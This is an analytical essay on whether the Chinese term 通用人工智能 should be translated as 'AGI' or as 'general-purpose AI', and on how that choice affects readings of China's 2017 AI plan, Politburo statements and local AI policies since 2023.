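# The Chinese term 通用人工智能 and its two meanings, AGI and general-purpose AI

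## What the Chinese term means and why English needs two

通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*) is a Chinese term for artificial intelligence that works across many kinds of task. It has two meanings, and English has a separate term for each. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most or all cognitive tasks. General-purpose AI is AI that people can use for many tasks, but it need not reach human level. The usual example is the large language models behind chatbots. The Chinese term appears in research papers, company announcements and government plans, and anyone translating these into English has to choose between "AGI" and "general-purpose AI".

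A sentence of eleven characters is enough to show the difficulty. In April 2023 the Politburo, the 24 senior officials near the top of the Chinese Communist Party, declared: 要重视通用人工智能发展. An English reader might get either of these:

- "We must attach importance to developing artificial general intelligence."
- "We must attach importance to developing general-purpose AI."

If the term is translated as "AGI", China's leaders seem to want a machine with the mental range of a person. If it is translated as "general-purpose AI", they seem to want more and better systems of a kind that already exists. Both translations are valid. In *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, Heide uses a third translation, "general artificial intelligence", and notes in a footnote that translators choose among all three depending on context.

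### The order of the words

通用 is an ordinary adjective meaning "for general use". 人工 means "artificial" and 智能 means "intelligence", and together they form the normal Chinese term for AI. 通用 modifies that whole compound, so 通用人工智能 literally means "general-use AI". 通用 has the same meaning in 通用大模型, "general-purpose large model", which is a large model not built for one industry.

In "artificial general intelligence", "general" describes only "intelligence", as the people who chose the English name intended. Ben Goertzel, the AI researcher who popularised the term, recalled in AI Podcast's *Origin of the term AGI (Ben Goertzel)* that colleagues had in mind the psychologists' "g factor", the general mental ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure. Psychologists already used the term "general intelligence", and AGI would be an artificial form of it.

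Chinese could copy the English word order, and a few writers do, with 人工通用智能. In *China's Advanced AI Research* (2022), William Hannas, Huey-Meei Chang and colleagues found this form far less common and hoped it would not catch on. Hannas and Chang work at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University centre that translates and analyses Chinese AI documents. The report treats the difference between the English and Chinese names as important. It argues that the English name suggests a comparison with the human mind, while the Chinese name specifies only that the AI is general, so the comparison is dropped, "possibly without thinking about it".

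That is a fair account of what the grammar permits, but the history of the term suggests that Chinese writers at first kept human ability as the standard.

### Where the term came from

Around 2002 Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book about AI with broad abilities "at the human level and beyond", and needed a title less provocative than "Real AI". According to Goertzel's *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Mark Gubrud, a Maryland researcher, had used the phrase in 1997, but it did not catch on. Hannas and Chang told Mercy Kuo of *The Diplomat* in an interview that Goertzel's colleague Pei Wang proposed 通用人工智能 for the same concept, and that Goertzel later admitted he preferred Wang's word order but feared people would misconstrue the acronym GAI.

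In Goertzel's slightly different account on the podcast, Wang argued for the English phrase "general artificial intelligence" because Chinese uses that order, and the group rejected it because GAI sounded like "gay". In both accounts, a small circle of researchers considered both names for one idea, and an awkward acronym helped decide the English word order. The difference in word order is therefore not good evidence of a national philosophy of AI.

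By 2011 the pairing was in use at Chinese universities. Wang, who teaches at Temple University in Philadelphia, gave a lecture that September. Peking University's notice for it, *通用人工智能的来龙去脉* (2011), translates the title as "An introduction to AGI" and describes the field's aim as "general-purpose systems with intelligence comparable to that of human beings", a phrase that contains both of today's meanings.

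Wang and Goertzel's *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a volume on the theory of AGI, defined the field as research that treats intelligence as "a general-purpose capability" extending to fundamentally new areas. Wang's online guide *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007, last updated in February 2026) lists several rival readings of the "G". The first is that an AGI can solve every problem that humans can solve. Wang calls this reading intuitive and widely accepted, but also reports the complaint that it takes humans as the measure of everything. Another is that an AGI can solve every computable problem. A third is that it can *try* to solve any problem that someone can represent to it, with no promise of success. Only the first uses human ability as the standard. The clear English distinction between AGI and general-purpose AI is therefore newer than the term AGI, and the founders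 of the field would not have recognised it.

### Breadth and strength

Much of the confusion comes from running together two ways of ranking AI.

One scale ranks systems by breadth. Specialised AI (专用人工智能), built for one task or a small set of tasks, is at the narrow end, and 通用人工智能 is at the broad end. The other scale ranks systems by how closely they approach a human mind, from weak AI (弱人工智能) to strong AI (强人工智能). In Chinese policy writing, "strong AI" means AI with human-like understanding or ability. Philosophers use the phrase more strictly. In Goertzel's summary, John Searle's "strong AI" is the hypothesis that a system which behaves as if it has a mind really has one.

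A system's place on one scale does not determine its place on the other. Goertzel disliked calling existing systems "weak" partly because Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, was "a rather strong chess player", but it could only play chess. A language model that drafts contracts, translates poems and writes code is plainly broad, but its breadth does not show whether it understands anything.

But Chinese writers sometimes merge the scales. The Chinese reference site MBAlib, in its entry *通用人工智能(Artificial General Intelligence, AGI)*, gives "strong AI" and "full AI" as other names for 通用人工智能, defines it as able to do any intellectual task a human can, and contrasts it with weak AI. A reader who learned the term there would assume it always meant human-level AI. Chinese philosophers have noticed the problem. Yan (2024), in *论通用人工智能之"通"*, an article on the first character of the term, separates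 two grounds for calling an AI 通, which lead to different demands on the technology. One is that the AI is not confined to one field, as specialised AI is, and the other is that it resembles human intelligence. In the same journal issue, Liu (2024), in *通用人工智能的复杂面孔*, complained that technical writing has no consistent definition of the term and no agreed way to measure it, and called this lack of a settled referent a "nominalist dilemma".

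### When the term means general-purpose AI

In English, "general-purpose AI" has become a label for a class of products already on the market. The European Union's AI Act applies it to a model that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". This definition, which Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, reproduces in *General-purpose AI models*, does not require human-level performance. Chinese is not an official EU language, so no official text establishes a Chinese equivalent, and each translator of the Act has to choose one.

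The International AI Safety Report, a survey of the science by an international team of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has an official Chinese summary. The report covers general-purpose AI, which it defines as AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks. The summary, Bengio, Mindermann and colleagues (2025), *国际人工智能安全报告*, translates the term as 通用型人工智能. The extra character, 型, means "type", so this is "AI of the general-use type". The translators probably added it to distinguish the term from the usual Chinese for AGI.

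The Chinese translation does not use the longer form consistently. The caption to a chart of test scores drops the 型 and calls the systems 通用人工智能 models. A sentence on the technology's benefits does the same, though the rest of its paragraph uses the longer form. The chart shows models that companies had announced between June 2023 and December 2024, so 通用人工智能 in the caption must mean general-purpose AI, not a future machine with human-level ability at everything. This is limited evidence, since the Chinese follows an English original and no Chinese official composed it, but it shows that the short form can mean general-purpose AI without looking odd in a Chinese sentence.

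The two meanings also overlap. The safety report covers today's most advanced systems and more powerful ones that may follow. A machine that matched people at everything would be usable for many tasks, so every AGI would be a general-purpose AI. The dispute is about how much more than general-purpose AI a Chinese writer means by the term. The University of Hong Kong's interpreting glossary illustrates its entry *artificial general intelligence (AGI) 通用人工智慧* with a February 2026 news story about researchers who argued in *Nature* that AGI already exists. For anyone who agrees with them, the two translations may refer to the same machines.

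### The case that the ambiguity is a distraction

Hannas and Chang told Kuo that the issue should be put to rest and that "both sides are talking the same endgame." They said their team had studied thousands of Chinese AI documents and found Chinese writers using the Chinese and English terms interchangeably, often with "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese.

For scientific writing, they have a good case. Chinese researchers read and publish in English, and many Chinese journals print an English abstract beside the Chinese one, so authors have to choose an English equivalent. Institutions do too. A sentence on a Peking University web page about the National Key Laboratory of General Artificial Intelligence lists "artificial general intelligence operating systems" among its tasks, with no sign that the writer saw a difference between the two phrases. Given this usage and Wang's part in the term's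 history, AGI is a sensible first guess for a computer science paper.

Party documents need separate treatment, for two reasons. First, an author who puts "AGI" in brackets has chosen an English equivalent for that document. The disputed texts, like the Politburo's sentence, have no such brackets, and a count of documents with the brackets gives little evidence of what the term means in those without. Second, the claim as Hannas and Chang put it to Kuo does not separate research papers from official texts, which have different authors and readers.

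Someone who wants to say "AGI" in Chinese will nearly always write 通用人工智能 or, as in the Hong Kong glossary, its variant with 智慧 for "intelligence". But 通用人工智能 doesn't always mean "AGI", as the caption in the safety report shows.

Hannas and Chang could reply that officials borrow their vocabulary from the scientists who advise them, and presumably some of the meaning too. That is reasonable, so scientific usage is some evidence about official usage. But a phrase can lose its technical sense when officials use it in a planning document, particularly if it is made of everyday words.

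### One research centre, several translations

The translation remains unsettled even in CSET's own publications. In 2022 Hannas and colleagues rejected "AGI" as ambiguous. They wrote that the term was so bound up with human cognition that it had "lost its operative value". In their view, it brought in consciousness, emotion and morality, and could lead AI developers to aim past what they needed or to ignore research in countries, such as China, less attached to the human model. They preferred "general AI". Based on hundreds of Chinese documents, they took 通用人工智能 to mean a search for more broadly capable AI, which might turn out less capable than people, about as capable, or more so. But they still translated Alibaba's ambition for one of its models as becoming the world's leading "AGI" model, where the Chinese has 通用性的人工智能, roughly "AI with the quality of generality".

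This is hard to reconcile with what Hannas and Chang told Kuo. In the interview, they described AGI as the ability to learn any intellectual task that a human can, and equated the Chinese term with that. In 2022, they had listed almost the same definition as an example of the human-centred thinking they wanted to avoid.

Two more renderings appeared in January 2025. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) used "general artificial intelligence", or GAI, and defined it as AI that equals or surpasses people in most mental skills, including planning, reasoning and creativity, across many kinds of task. The word order is the same as in 2022, but the meaning is close to what most English speakers call AGI.

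In the same month, CSET translated Yuan (2025), *Song-Chun Zhu*, an article based on an interview with the head of the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. This time it translated 通用人工智能 as "general purpose AI". In a note, the translator acknowledged that "AGI" was also possible but avoided it because Chinese writers who use 通用人工智能 usually mean broadly capable AI rather than AI that resembles human cognition. The translator cited the 2022 report for this.

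The CSET translators' reasoning may well be right as a rule of thumb, but it looks wrong for Zhu. In the interview, Zhu says that general AI must align with human logical thinking, and describes a test for it modelled on the developmental tests given to infants. Zhu also uses the term "AGI" in English. The abstract of a talk at the machine learning conference ICLR, *Framework, Prototype, Definition and Benchmark*, describes the institute's work as "AGI" and offers "TongAI" as another name, a pun on the character 通.

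### What a translator can go on

No single English translation of 通用人工智能 works everywhere, so translators have to choose between "AGI" and "general-purpose AI" based on the document. Four kinds of evidence help, but each can mislead.

If a Chinese text includes the letters "AGI", then "AGI" is the natural translation. But the writer may have used the letters only because they are the dictionary equivalent of 通用人工智能. Two philosophers at Xiamen University, Wang Xiaoyang and Ma Xun, write of 通用人工智能 "represented by ChatGPT", and their English abstract translates the term as "artificial general intelligence (AGI)". They also argue that 通用人工智能 is impossible in principle. From the letters alone, a reader could not tell whether their argument was about an existing chatbot or the human-like mind that some people expect chatbots to become.

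When a text contrasts 通用人工智能 with specialised AI, the term probably refers to breadth. When the contrast is with weak AI, it probably refers to human likeness. But AGI is sometimes contrasted with specialised AI too. Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *Institute of Artificial General Intelligence*, for example, describes its mission, in English, as taking machines from "specialized domains" to "human-level generalization capabilities".

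**A definition** supplied by the author should outweigh the translator's habits, but many definitions don't settle whether the term means AGI or general-purpose AI. According to Heide, the *Economic Daily*, a state newspaper that explains the Party's economic policies, defined the Politburo's term as an AI system with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability". That sounds like more than a chatbot, but it doesn't say how much of each quality is required, and someone impressed by today's language models could claim they have all four. The definition also came from the newspaper rather than the Politburo.

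Official plans usually list what they will support, which is often more concrete than their terminology. After the Politburo meeting, the Beijing city government issued measures to promote 通用人工智能. It promised to pool and subsidise computing power for teams building large models, and to gather training data through a partnership with nine initial members. This support amounts to industrial policy for language models, which fits "general-purpose AI", but a laboratory hoping to reach AGI through language models needs the same chips and data as a company selling a customer service bot. Hannas and colleagues point out that the measures also called for "new paths" to 通用人工智能, including brain-inspired AI and "embodied" AI, which learns by acting in the physical world. Those look like investments in something beyond chatbots, although a city that wants a robotics industry would have reason to fund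 some of them anyway.

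## Did China's 2017 AI plan set a goal of building AGI?

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, a long document on how the country should develop AI up to 2030. Some analysts have since written that the plan announced China's intention to build AGI. The characters 通用人工智能 appear in it once, in a box of research topics, as part of the phrase 数据驱动的通用人工智能数学模型与理论. The parts of this phrase mean "data-driven", "general-use", "AI", and "mathematical models and theories".

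People who argue about the plan tend to focus on how to translate those eighteen characters. But a better translation can't settle whether a government sets a goal by listing a research topic.

### One phrase in four translations

Here is the phrase in four English versions:

- DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017): "data-driven common AI data models and theories"
- Foundation for Law and International Affairs' *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017): "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical model and theory"
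- Matthew Johnson, in the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (2025): "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory"
- Chan (2026), in *Does China care about AGI?*: "data-driven AGI mathematical models and theories"

DigiChina, a project that translates Chinese technology policy, began at the think tank New America and is now at Stanford. Its translation uses the phrase "common AI data models", which sounds like a shared format for databases and would not lead a reader to think of AGI. ("Data models" is probably a mistake, since the Chinese has "mathematical models".) A reader who searched the translation for "general" would find "key general technologies", but there "general" translates a different Chinese word, 共性, meaning "shared". The Foundation for Law and International Affairs' translation uses "common" for 共性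 and "general" for 通用, so its readers see the words "general artificial intelligence" but have to guess whether they mean AGI.

Johnson uses almost the same English but also interprets it, writing that the plan "defines" new-generation AI to include this research, and so made generalisable intelligence "a core research target and policy horizon". A reader would conclude that AGI was part of the strategy from the beginning. Later in the same article, though, Johnson writes that Chinese policy in 2017–2018 "stopped short of invoking" 通用人工智能 by name, which is hard to reconcile with having quoted the term earlier.

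Chan gives the phrase less weight than the other analysts do, but translates it as "AGI", the strongest of the four renderings. Chan says the plan mentions this research only "once in passing", and testified to a US House committee in April 2026 that AGI is not Chinese policymakers' goal. On its own, the translation would suggest that the State Council wanted what American AI companies want, and anyone who saw only Johnson's and Chan's translations would probably get their positions the wrong way round.

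The Chinese phrase is also grammatically ambiguous, which is not visible in any of the four versions. Chinese has no spaces between words, and 通用 could describe either the AI or the models. Most translators take the phrase to mean models and theories of general AI, but it could also mean general-use models and theories for AI, meaning mathematics that works across many applications. In a parallel phrase from the same box, 群体智能通用计算范式与模型, 通用 describes the "computing paradigms" for swarm intelligence, not the swarm intelligence. On the second reading, the plan never uses the term 通用人工智能, even though its six characters appear in a row. The first reading is more natural because Chinese researchers already used 通用人工智能 as a fixed term, though DigiChina's "common" would fit the second.

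### Where the phrase sits

The plan's Chinese text uses 通用 five more times, to describe computing paradigms, a hybrid computing architecture, software, technical standards shared by military and civilian users, and chips. All five uses have the everyday sense, "for general use". The plan never uses the terms for specialised AI (专用人工智能) or strong AI (强人工智能), so a translator cannot use either contrast as a guide. A search for 强人工智能 produces hits, but in each one 强 is the end of a verb such as 加强, "strengthen", and is followed by the ordinary word for AI.

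The phrase's position is more informative. It comes last in the first of the box's eight entries, which is on "big data intelligence". In the main text, the drafters put big data intelligence among theories with clear practical aims, which they expected to upgrade existing AI technology. They listed advanced machine learning, brain-inspired computing and quantum computing in a separate paragraph, on research that might change the whole paradigm of AI. If they thought of 通用人工智能 as a machine with the mental range of a person, it is odd that they put it with the practical work.

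The consultancy Sinolytics takes a middle position. It says that China's central government has not formally made AGI a goal, but that the plan lists AGI theory as a topic for exploratory research. This is nearly right, but the phrase does not appear in the plan's category called "exploratory research".

The drafters wanted work on big data intelligence to advance unsupervised learning and reasoning, and to produce data-driven models with "natural language understanding at the core". In hindsight, this looks much like a description of large language models. The drafters almost certainly didn't have today's chatbots in mind, but the passage fits a search for broadly useful systems at least as well as a search for an artificial person.

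### The targets, and how 2030 became a date for AGI

The plan has a section headed "strategic objectives", with three deadlines.

| Year | Intended standing | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with advanced world levels | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | Some technologies and applications at a world-leading level | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan |
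| 2030 | Theories, technologies and applications at world-leading levels; the "world's primary AI innovation center" | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan |

The objectives also include research breakthroughs in AI that can learn autonomously by 2025, and in brain-inspired, autonomous, hybrid and swarm intelligence by 2030. 通用人工智能 is not among the objectives. China could meet every industrial target in the table by selling enough specialised AI products, such as face recognition, factory robots and self-driving cars.

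Triolo and Goodrich (2018), in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, called the ambition to become the primary AI innovation centre by 2030 "attention-grabbing". "Primary" is a translator's choice. The Chinese adjective, 主要, can mean "main" or "major", and Chinese has no articles, so the phrase could also be translated as "a major AI innovation centre". The summary in the OECD's *National New Generation AI Plan* also uses "primary" and adds the industry figures, but does not mention AGI among those objectives.

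American debate has separated the 2030 date from these details. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* quotes OpenAI's claim that China is "determined to overtake us by 2030", alongside calls for a "Manhattan Project for AI" and the argument that America must beat China to AGI. The 2030 date presumably comes from the 2017 plan. The goal of becoming an innovation centre is restated as leading the world in AI, then as overtaking the United States. Once people take the contest to be a race to AGI, 2030 looks like China's deadline for building it. This can happen without anyone saying anything plainly false. An article in The Wire China objects that China's top leaders have yet to make AGI "a national priority or target".

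CSET's researchers made a similar leap from another of the plan's phrases, "first-mover advantage" (先发优势). In 2022, Hannas and colleagues took it to imply an ever-widening lead, because they expected AI to generate better versions of itself. That is a serious argument about what might happen if one country got far enough ahead, but the plan's drafters used the phrase much as a business strategist would and did not connect it with self-improving AI.

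### CSET's case that the plan announced an AGI goal

Hannas, Huey-Meei Chang, the neuroscientist Max Riesenhuber and the data scientist Daniel Chou state the opposing view most directly in a 2023 CSET study of cognitive AI research. They open by saying that the plan announced China's intent to create "broadly capable artificial intelligence", which they equate with AGI. In their introduction they add that the plan names general AI as a key to dominating world AI, and presents brain-inspired AI as a path towards it.

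Their endnote cites the whole plan rather than a specific passage. The only passage that contains the term supports neither addition. It connects 通用人工智能 with big data, while brain-inspired computing has its own entry six places further down the box, and that entry doesn't mention general AI. The English term is again part of the problem. If "AGI" means only broadly capable AI, the opening claim is fairly modest, but most readers will take "AGI" to mean much more.

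Most of the study instead examines whether Chinese scientists are doing research that could lead to AGI. The team drew up a dozen research areas, including memory, common-sense reasoning, artificial emotion and learning from very few examples. They searched academic databases in Chinese and English for papers from 2018 to 2022 and used expert judgement to decide which to include. This left 850 papers by more than 2,000 authors. They found work in every area, plus 61 papers that discussed AGI itself without tackling a specific component, and concluded that China's effort is genuine.

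This deserves weight as evidence about Chinese science. Hannas and his co-authors are open about its limits. They excluded thousands of papers on routine applications such as driverless cars, they don't claim that the rest represent Chinese AI research in general, and outsiders cannot reproduce the experts' choices. Some of the research areas, such as computer vision and reinforcement learning, would also appear in any country with a large AI field.

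This is weak evidence about the plan, because scientists can pursue AGI without a government target. An earlier CSET study found similar research in 352 Chinese papers with an average publication date of 2016, the year before the plan came out.

### The plan's most ambitious passages

A better case for CSET's reading is available in parts of the plan that do not use the term 通用人工智能.

The drafters wanted advanced machine learning to produce AI with "strong generalization capabilities", and Johnson treats this as part of the same ambition. In machine learning, generalisation is a model's ability to handle examples that were not in its training data. A narrow system can generalise well, as a spam filter does when it catches new kinds of spam. But AGI researchers hope for systems that generalise to wholly unfamiliar tasks, and "strong" generalisation could also mean that.

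Brain-inspired computing is a stronger candidate for an AGI goal because it appears among the 2030 objectives. The plan includes developing theories of brain-like memory, learning and reasoning, and building systems capable of common-sense reasoning. Many AGI researchers would find these goals familiar. But the plan also includes brain-inspired chips that use less energy, and such chips can save energy without giving a computer a human range of abilities.

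In the sentence on hybrid intelligence, which combines people and machines, the drafters wanted systems whose learning and thinking "approach or exceed human intelligence levels". This is the closest the plan comes to defining AGI. But a hybrid system includes a person, and the box mentions humans "in the loop" and cooperation between brains and machines. A doctor with a good diagnostic program may well outperform a doctor alone, without anyone having built AGI. The word "approach" is harder to explain this way, because a team that included a person and only approached human level would be worse than the person working alone. The drafters may therefore have been thinking, at least partly, of what the machine could do by itself.

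Hannas and Chang argued to Kuo that Chinese writers use 通用人工智能 and AGI interchangeably. Their argument is also more persuasive for the plan's box than for a Politburo statement, because the box lists scientific topics and its vocabulary presumably came from scientists.

### What legislators heard in 2018

A lecture to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, gives some evidence of how a senior scientist explained these ideas to officials. The lecturer was Tan Tieniu, a computer vision professor and deputy secretary-general of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. DigiChina published the translation in *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy* (Tan 2018).

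Tan divided AI into specialised and general. Specialised AI handled one well-defined task and had produced the field's recent successes, such as the Go program AlphaGo. General AI was "still in its starting phase". Tan's model for it was the human brain, which can see, judge, learn and plan, and apply what it learns in one case to others. Tan also called general AI "strong AI", which combined the idea of broad ability with that of likeness to humans.

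This counts against confidently translating the 2017 phrase as "general-purpose AI", which today brings to mind products people already use. In 2018 Tan told legislators about something that did not yet exist and that was measured against a human standard. An official who came across 通用人工智能 at the time could easily have understood it that way.

But the lecture is weak evidence that China had made general AI a national goal. Tan called human-level intelligence the field's "grand ultimate goal", but argued for reasonable, staged goals on the way to it and blamed unrealistic goals for several of AI's past slumps. Tan also criticised people who expected general intelligence very soon.

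More tellingly, Tan did not cite the plan as an example of others working on general AI. The examples Tan gave were an American government research strategy, DeepMind's founder Demis Hassabis and a Microsoft laboratory. Tan mentioned the Chinese plan in the next part of the lecture, as evidence of interest in hybrid intelligence, and again near the end, summing up its 2030 ambitions with the trillion-yuan industry figures. One lecture cannot prove how the whole government read the plan, but if the State Council had announced a goal of building AGI the year before, it would have been an obvious example to include.

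### Is a research topic a national goal?

One article bluntly rejects the AGI claim in its title, which includes the word "No" and states that the 2017 plan "did not include a goal of building AGI". A commenter cited the article in *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5 year plan*, a discussion of China's 2026 Five-Year Plan on the forum LessWrong, and summarised it as arguing that "general-purpose artificial intelligence" is a better translation than AGI. The discussion also includes the more cautious view that the phrase is ambiguous and could refer to something like AGI.

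The article's title is right even if Chan's "AGI" is exactly what the drafters meant. On that reading, they asked researchers to study mathematical models and theories of AGI, but they set no date or measure of success for this work, although they set both for the size of the AI industry. The same box also invites research into quantum patterns in human cognition, which is not a national goal, so being listed there isn't enough to make a topic one.

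The plan created a major national science project whose scope included big data intelligence, the heading above the disputed phrase. Even though 通用人工智能 was only a listed topic, a laboratory seeking money to work on it could cite a State Council document that encouraged the theory behind it. Chan's "in passing" is therefore a little too dismissive, but Johnson's "core research target" is much too strong. In 2017 the State Council endorsed theoretical research that may have been about AGI, but it did not set a goal of building AGI.

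## Party and government documents since 2023

In the years after the 2017 plan, central documents rarely mentioned general AI. Heide dates the change to late April 2023, when the Politburo held a closed meeting to review the economy. Xinhua, the state news agency, published the meeting's official summary, or readout, which contained the sentence 要重视通用人工智能发展. No earlier Politburo readout had promoted 通用人工智能.

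### The Politburo readout of April 2023

The term appeared in a passage on industrial policy, which Irene and Westgarth translated in *Xi Talks AGI + The UK's S&T Policy Renaissance*, a post on the newsletter ChinaTalk. The leaders call for self-reliance in science and technology, a stronger electric-vehicle industry, more charging stations and a better power grid before they mention 通用人工智能. The rest of the sentence that mentions it is about building an innovation ecosystem and preventing risks. The passage does not define the term or mention human ability.

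The post translates the term as "general artificial intelligence", but its commentary switches to "AGI" in a question about what would need to happen before China could declare that it had achieved AGI. That question makes sense only if the Politburo meant AGI, because China already had general-purpose AI in the chatbots that Baidu and Alibaba had launched.

The *South China Morning Post*, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported the sentence as news about AGI. In *China's leadership wants to embrace AI advances but also control risks*, Jiang and Feng wrote that China's leaders had gone public with their concerns about AGI, which they called "a more powerful version of current AI technologies". That definition is loose enough to include the next release of ChatGPT. Much of their article is about ChatGPT, its Chinese competitors, and draft rules that the internet regulator had issued that month to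 keep subversion, violence and pornography out of AI-generated content. Those rules suggest that the Politburo used "risks" to mean ordinary problems like these rather than a machine escaping human control.

"General-purpose AI" is probably the better translation of the Politburo's sentence, though nothing in the readout rules out "AGI". The best argument for "AGI" is the timing. In a debate ChinaTalk later staged between a Believer and a Skeptic, the Believer argues that everyone was talking about AGI in spring 2023, so the leaders must have discussed human-level AI before they approved the term. Perhaps they did, but people were talking about AGI because of ChatGPT. That summer, Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, suggested at an AI conference in Beijing that ChatGPT would bring a "new industrial revolution", according to the summary in CSIS's *Brain-Computer Intelligence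 and Human-Computer Collaboration are Important Directions for AI Development* (2023).

### How the Party's newspapers explained it

The Skeptic relies on an article that the *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, ran a couple of months after the meeting. State media usually clarify big policy announcements afterwards, and this article cited the Politburo and distinguished specialised AI from 通用人工智能. According to ChinaTalk, it put 通用人工智能 in its "early stages". The Skeptic concludes that the leaders meant systems that can do several tasks, not AI that could outthink people.

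That doesn't follow, because Tan Tieniu drew the same contrast in his 2018 lecture to legislators and had a humanlike machine in mind.

The examples in newspapers are better evidence. In *AI to drive China's new wave of tech revolution, industrial transformation*, Nurmamat reported on a *People's Daily* commentary from mid-2023 about what the *South China Morning Post* translated as "artificial general intelligence". The commentary expected benefits for office work, drug development, remote sensing and meteorology. Weather forecasting does not require a machine with the full range of human mental abilities. The *Post* was also inconsistent in its wording, since the promise to unleash the potential of "artificial general intelligence" under the headline became a promise about "artificial intelligence" in the text. In July 2023 the People's Daily (2023) also printed a digest of an *Economic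 Daily* article that quoted the Politburo's sentence and recommended public funding, better digital infrastructure, training for engineers and light regulation.

In *通用人工智能发展和治理需同步* (2023), published on Huanqiu, the website of the *Global Times* newspaper, a Chinese commentator distinguishes two meanings of 通用人工智能. The media and the public use the term for AI that can handle many kinds of task. Specialists use it to mean 人工通用智能, which follows the word order of the English "artificial general intelligence". This is AI that matches or surpasses people in every respect, also called "strong AI" or "super AI". The commentator wants to encourage the first kind and strictly guard against the second.

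This is only an opinion piece, but it shows that an informed Chinese reader could take the Politburo's sentence as support for one technology and a warning about another. It also shows how hard it is to avoid the ambiguity, because the writer calls 通用人工智能 "the ultimate goal" of AI development just before drawing the distinction. If the term has the specialists' meaning there, the writer is describing the same technology as both the ultimate goal and something to guard against.

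### What Beijing and the industry ministry paid for

The Beijing city government's measures of May 2023, 北京市促进通用人工智能创新发展的若干措施, use the term in their title. AGORA, an online database of AI laws and policies, lists them as *Measures for Promoting Innovation and Development of Artificial General Intelligence in Beijing* (2023). Heide uses "General Artificial Intelligence". Matthew Johnson's article for the Jamestown Foundation uses "General Artificial Intelligence" for the title in an endnote and "AGI" in the main text.

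"General-purpose AI" would fit most of the contents better than either. There are 21 items:

- Three are about computing power and three about training data.
- Four are about large models: algorithms, data tools, evaluation, and supporting software and hardware.
- Six are about applications, in government services, medicine, scientific research, finance, self-driving cars and city management.
- Four are about regulation.
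- One, item 11, is about new paths to 通用人工智能.

In the AGORA translation, the city promises to "promote the practical application of AGI technologies in government services", which includes answering residents' questions about policy. AGI did not exist in May 2023. If the translation had said "general-purpose AI", readers would have understood that the city planned to use language models in its offices.

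Item 11, by contrast, lists basic theory and general intelligent agents alongside embodied and brain-inspired AI, so "AGI" is quite plausible there. A careful translator might therefore use two English terms for the same Chinese term in one document. Heide also found an interest in "intent alignment", or getting models to do what people intend, and saw the measures as a shift towards the approach of OpenAI and DeepMind. That interpretation is fair, although companies also want customer service bots to follow instructions.

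Other local governments adopted the term. Anhui province wrote a three-year action plan for 通用人工智能 and co-hosted a national competition that drew more than 300 project teams. A competition in Inner Mongolia drew over 120 companies. Both competitions were for "innovation application", and contestants can only apply technology that already exists, though Johnson presents the competitions as steps towards AGI.

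The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology made 通用人工智能 a focus of a funding round. According to ChinaTalk, the projects aimed to set up data centres with 1,024 GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, by 2025, while American companies were building clusters of 100,000. ChinaTalk's Skeptic calls the Chinese figure "a rounding error" and mocks the ministry for listing the term with the metaverse, humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces.

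The number is good evidence against a crash programme but weaker evidence about what the term means, because a ministry can mean AGI and spend very little on it. The list may even count slightly against the Skeptic. Its other entries were mostly technologies that officials hoped would one day become industries, so chatbots that companies were already selling would be an odd fit.

### What experts wrote and leaders left out in 2025

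In February 2025 the *People's Daily* published *Seizing the Historic Opportunity for the Development of Artificial Intelligence* by Gao Wen, the director of Pengcheng Laboratory, who had once briefed Xi Jinping on AI. Gao called AI "a strategic high ground in great power competition". Later in the full Chinese text, which the technology site Laoyaoba reposted, he writes that AI worldwide is moving from weak AI to strong AI. He expects strong AI to disrupt everything in the longer term, and writes that whoever achieves the breakthrough first will control future development. ChinaTalk's Believer quotes the remark about the transition but not the one about achieving the breakthrough first, although the second suggests a race much more strongly.

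Gao uses 通用人工智能 as a separate term, writing that large models have "raised the curtain" on it and will remain the main route for its development for the foreseeable future. So Gao is describing something whose development has begun but is not complete. Gao recommends Chinese-made chips, a national computing network, open-source models and the use of AI in more industries, but not a project to build strong AI.

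In April 2025 Xi led a Politburo study session on AI, the first since 2018. The Chinese text of the readout uses 新一代人工智能, "new-generation AI", the phrase from the title of the 2017 plan. CSET's translation of the readout, Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), does not contain "AGI" or "general AI". Xi asked for breakthroughs in basic theory, advanced chips and software, and for a strong focus on applications.

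The readout's omission of AGI doesn't reveal much about whether Xi cares about it, because the readout also leaves out a technology that Chinese officials were regulating. Helen Toner of CSET, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' reactions, noticed that it doesn't mention generative AI, large language models, reasoning models, agents or general-purpose AI either. Toner thinks these developments may not especially interest the Politburo, but she also points out that Chinese officials had been busy writing standards and rules for generative AI.

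Other contributors drew firmer conclusions from the same text. Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, thought China believed it could win through adoption rather than a race to "elusive" AGI. Johanna Costigan of the Paulson Institute thought policymakers were "tacitly supportive" of AGI, provided it was useful to the economy and reasonably safe. Both may be right about China, but the readout alone is not enough to support either conclusion.

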